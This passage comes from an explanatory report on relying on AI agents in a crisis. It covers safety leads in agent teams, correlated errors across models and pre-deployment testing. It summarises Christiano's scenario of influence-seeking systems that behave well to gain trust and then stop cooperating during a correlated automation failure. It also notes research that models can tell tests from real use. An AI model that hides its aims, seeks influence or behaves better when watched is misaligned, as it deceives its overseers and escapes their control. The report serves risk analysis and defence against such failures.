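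Naming one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it, often helped. Having agents review one another's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably help. In the sepsis task, adding a lead raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, while using a single agent raised it by 24. The lead's effect varied between models. In the most reliable arrangement, there was a lead and the manager also wrote a document at the start setting out the safety requirements for the whole system.

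These results come only from Claude models. The teams that caught fewer patients also spent less, and the researchers chose a single agent's balance between the two as the standard. Still, the mechanism fits the earlier harbour pilots example, in which one agent counts patients, another counts pilots, and no agent checks whether they are the same people. Keeping to an assigned task is often good conduct, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work uninvited can also do damage. Naming a lead resolves the conflict by giving one agent explicit permission to look at everything and stop the plan.

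### When a shock reaches many systems at once

Others besides the ministry will be using AI. In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how a society that relies on many automated systems could lose control of them all at once.

Christiano's essay begins with systems that pursue what people can measure, such as a police system that might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. It then argues that training may also produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would behave well as long as good behaviour earned them more trust, so people would see little wrong. Fixing small failures promptly could even prevent the medium-sized ones that would have served as a warning.

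In Christiano's scenario, the breakdown comes during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail in response to the shock. Their failures create conditions even less like those the other systems were trained on, so those systems begin to fail too, while frightened people make mistakes of their own. Christiano calls this a *correlated automation failure*. If society depends on the systems too heavily to recover, those that sought influence no longer have a reason to cooperate.

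In the invented case, a grid operator's model might respond to an unfamiliar pattern of demand by cutting power to the district with the fuel depot. When the depot stops responding, a delivery model sends its lorries elsewhere. Deliveries to hospitals then run late, so the hospitals' models triple their orders, which the delivery model classifies as a surge in patients. None of these systems has a hidden aim, so the cascade is possible even if Christiano is wrong about influence-seeking. Christiano admits not knowing how often training would produce influence-seeking, and grants that any precise description of a catastrophe is unlikely to come true.

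### Why models make the same mistakes

A cascade is more likely if the systems share weaknesses. Many companies and agencies use the same few models, and different models learn from overlapping data, so the systems may all misread an unfamiliar situation in the same way.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much this matters for forecasting. If the errors of N forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth about

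N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten copies of a Llama model had a correlation of 0.70, which made them worth about 1.4 forecasters. Even a thousand copies would be worth no more than that. When the researchers compared models from four different families, the correlation fell to 0.40, and ten forecasters with that correlation are worth about 2.2. Training models towards answers that people prefer raised the correlation, from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model. These were fairly small models answering questions about popular misconceptions, which may exaggerate how often they err together.

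Better models may not solve the problem of models behaving alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models traded more alike in 64 invented market situations, and that sharing a developer made no significant difference.

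Ross and colleagues also simulated whole markets. When the information was accurate, prices stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When every model read the same commentary, which falsely described the published value as 25 to 30 percent too high, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. Similar models are therefore an advantage unless something misleads all of them. In a war, an army could try to mislead them with a false report that a port has reopened.

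Correlated errors also weaken any plan to have one model check another. Suppose two models each answer 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent of questions, so the second model misses a tenth of the first one's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.40, both are wrong on 0.1² + 0.40 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.6 percent, and the second model misses almost half. Dung and Mai make the same point about layered AI safety measures, which protect people only to the extent that they don't all fail together.

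Using models from different families and giving agents different roles both help. In experiments by Begin and colleagues, roles such as sceptic or subject specialist lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Separate sources of information should help against false reports. The ministry could have one model work from hospital records and another from satellite images of the port, and have a person phone the harbour master. It can also measure the correlation by giving its models the same test questions and counting how often they get the same ones wrong.

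### Testing conduct before relying on it

None of these experiments tests conduct in a real catastrophe. The closest the ministry can come beforehand is to add situations where good conduct has a downside to its tests of skill. It can silence one hospital's phones and see whether the model still includes that hospital in the diesel schedule. It can make the official who approves fuel releases unreachable for six hours and see whether the model contacts the deputy or releases the fuel anyway. It can also leave out the number of infections at which an army would close a port and check that the model admits it doesn't know. The ministry should run these tests on the whole team of agents and on each agent alone.

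A model that breaks no rule in 200 independent trials could still have a true violation rate as high as about 1.5 percent. Over the 1,500 decisions in a thirty-day plan, at 50 a day, that rate would mean about 22 violations. Barzdukas and colleagues note extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial tests from real use, so the model may also behave better in a test than in the crisis. The ministry can limit the damage by letting the model schedule deliveries that officials can correct the next day, while the envoys make the final decision on what to offer for a port.
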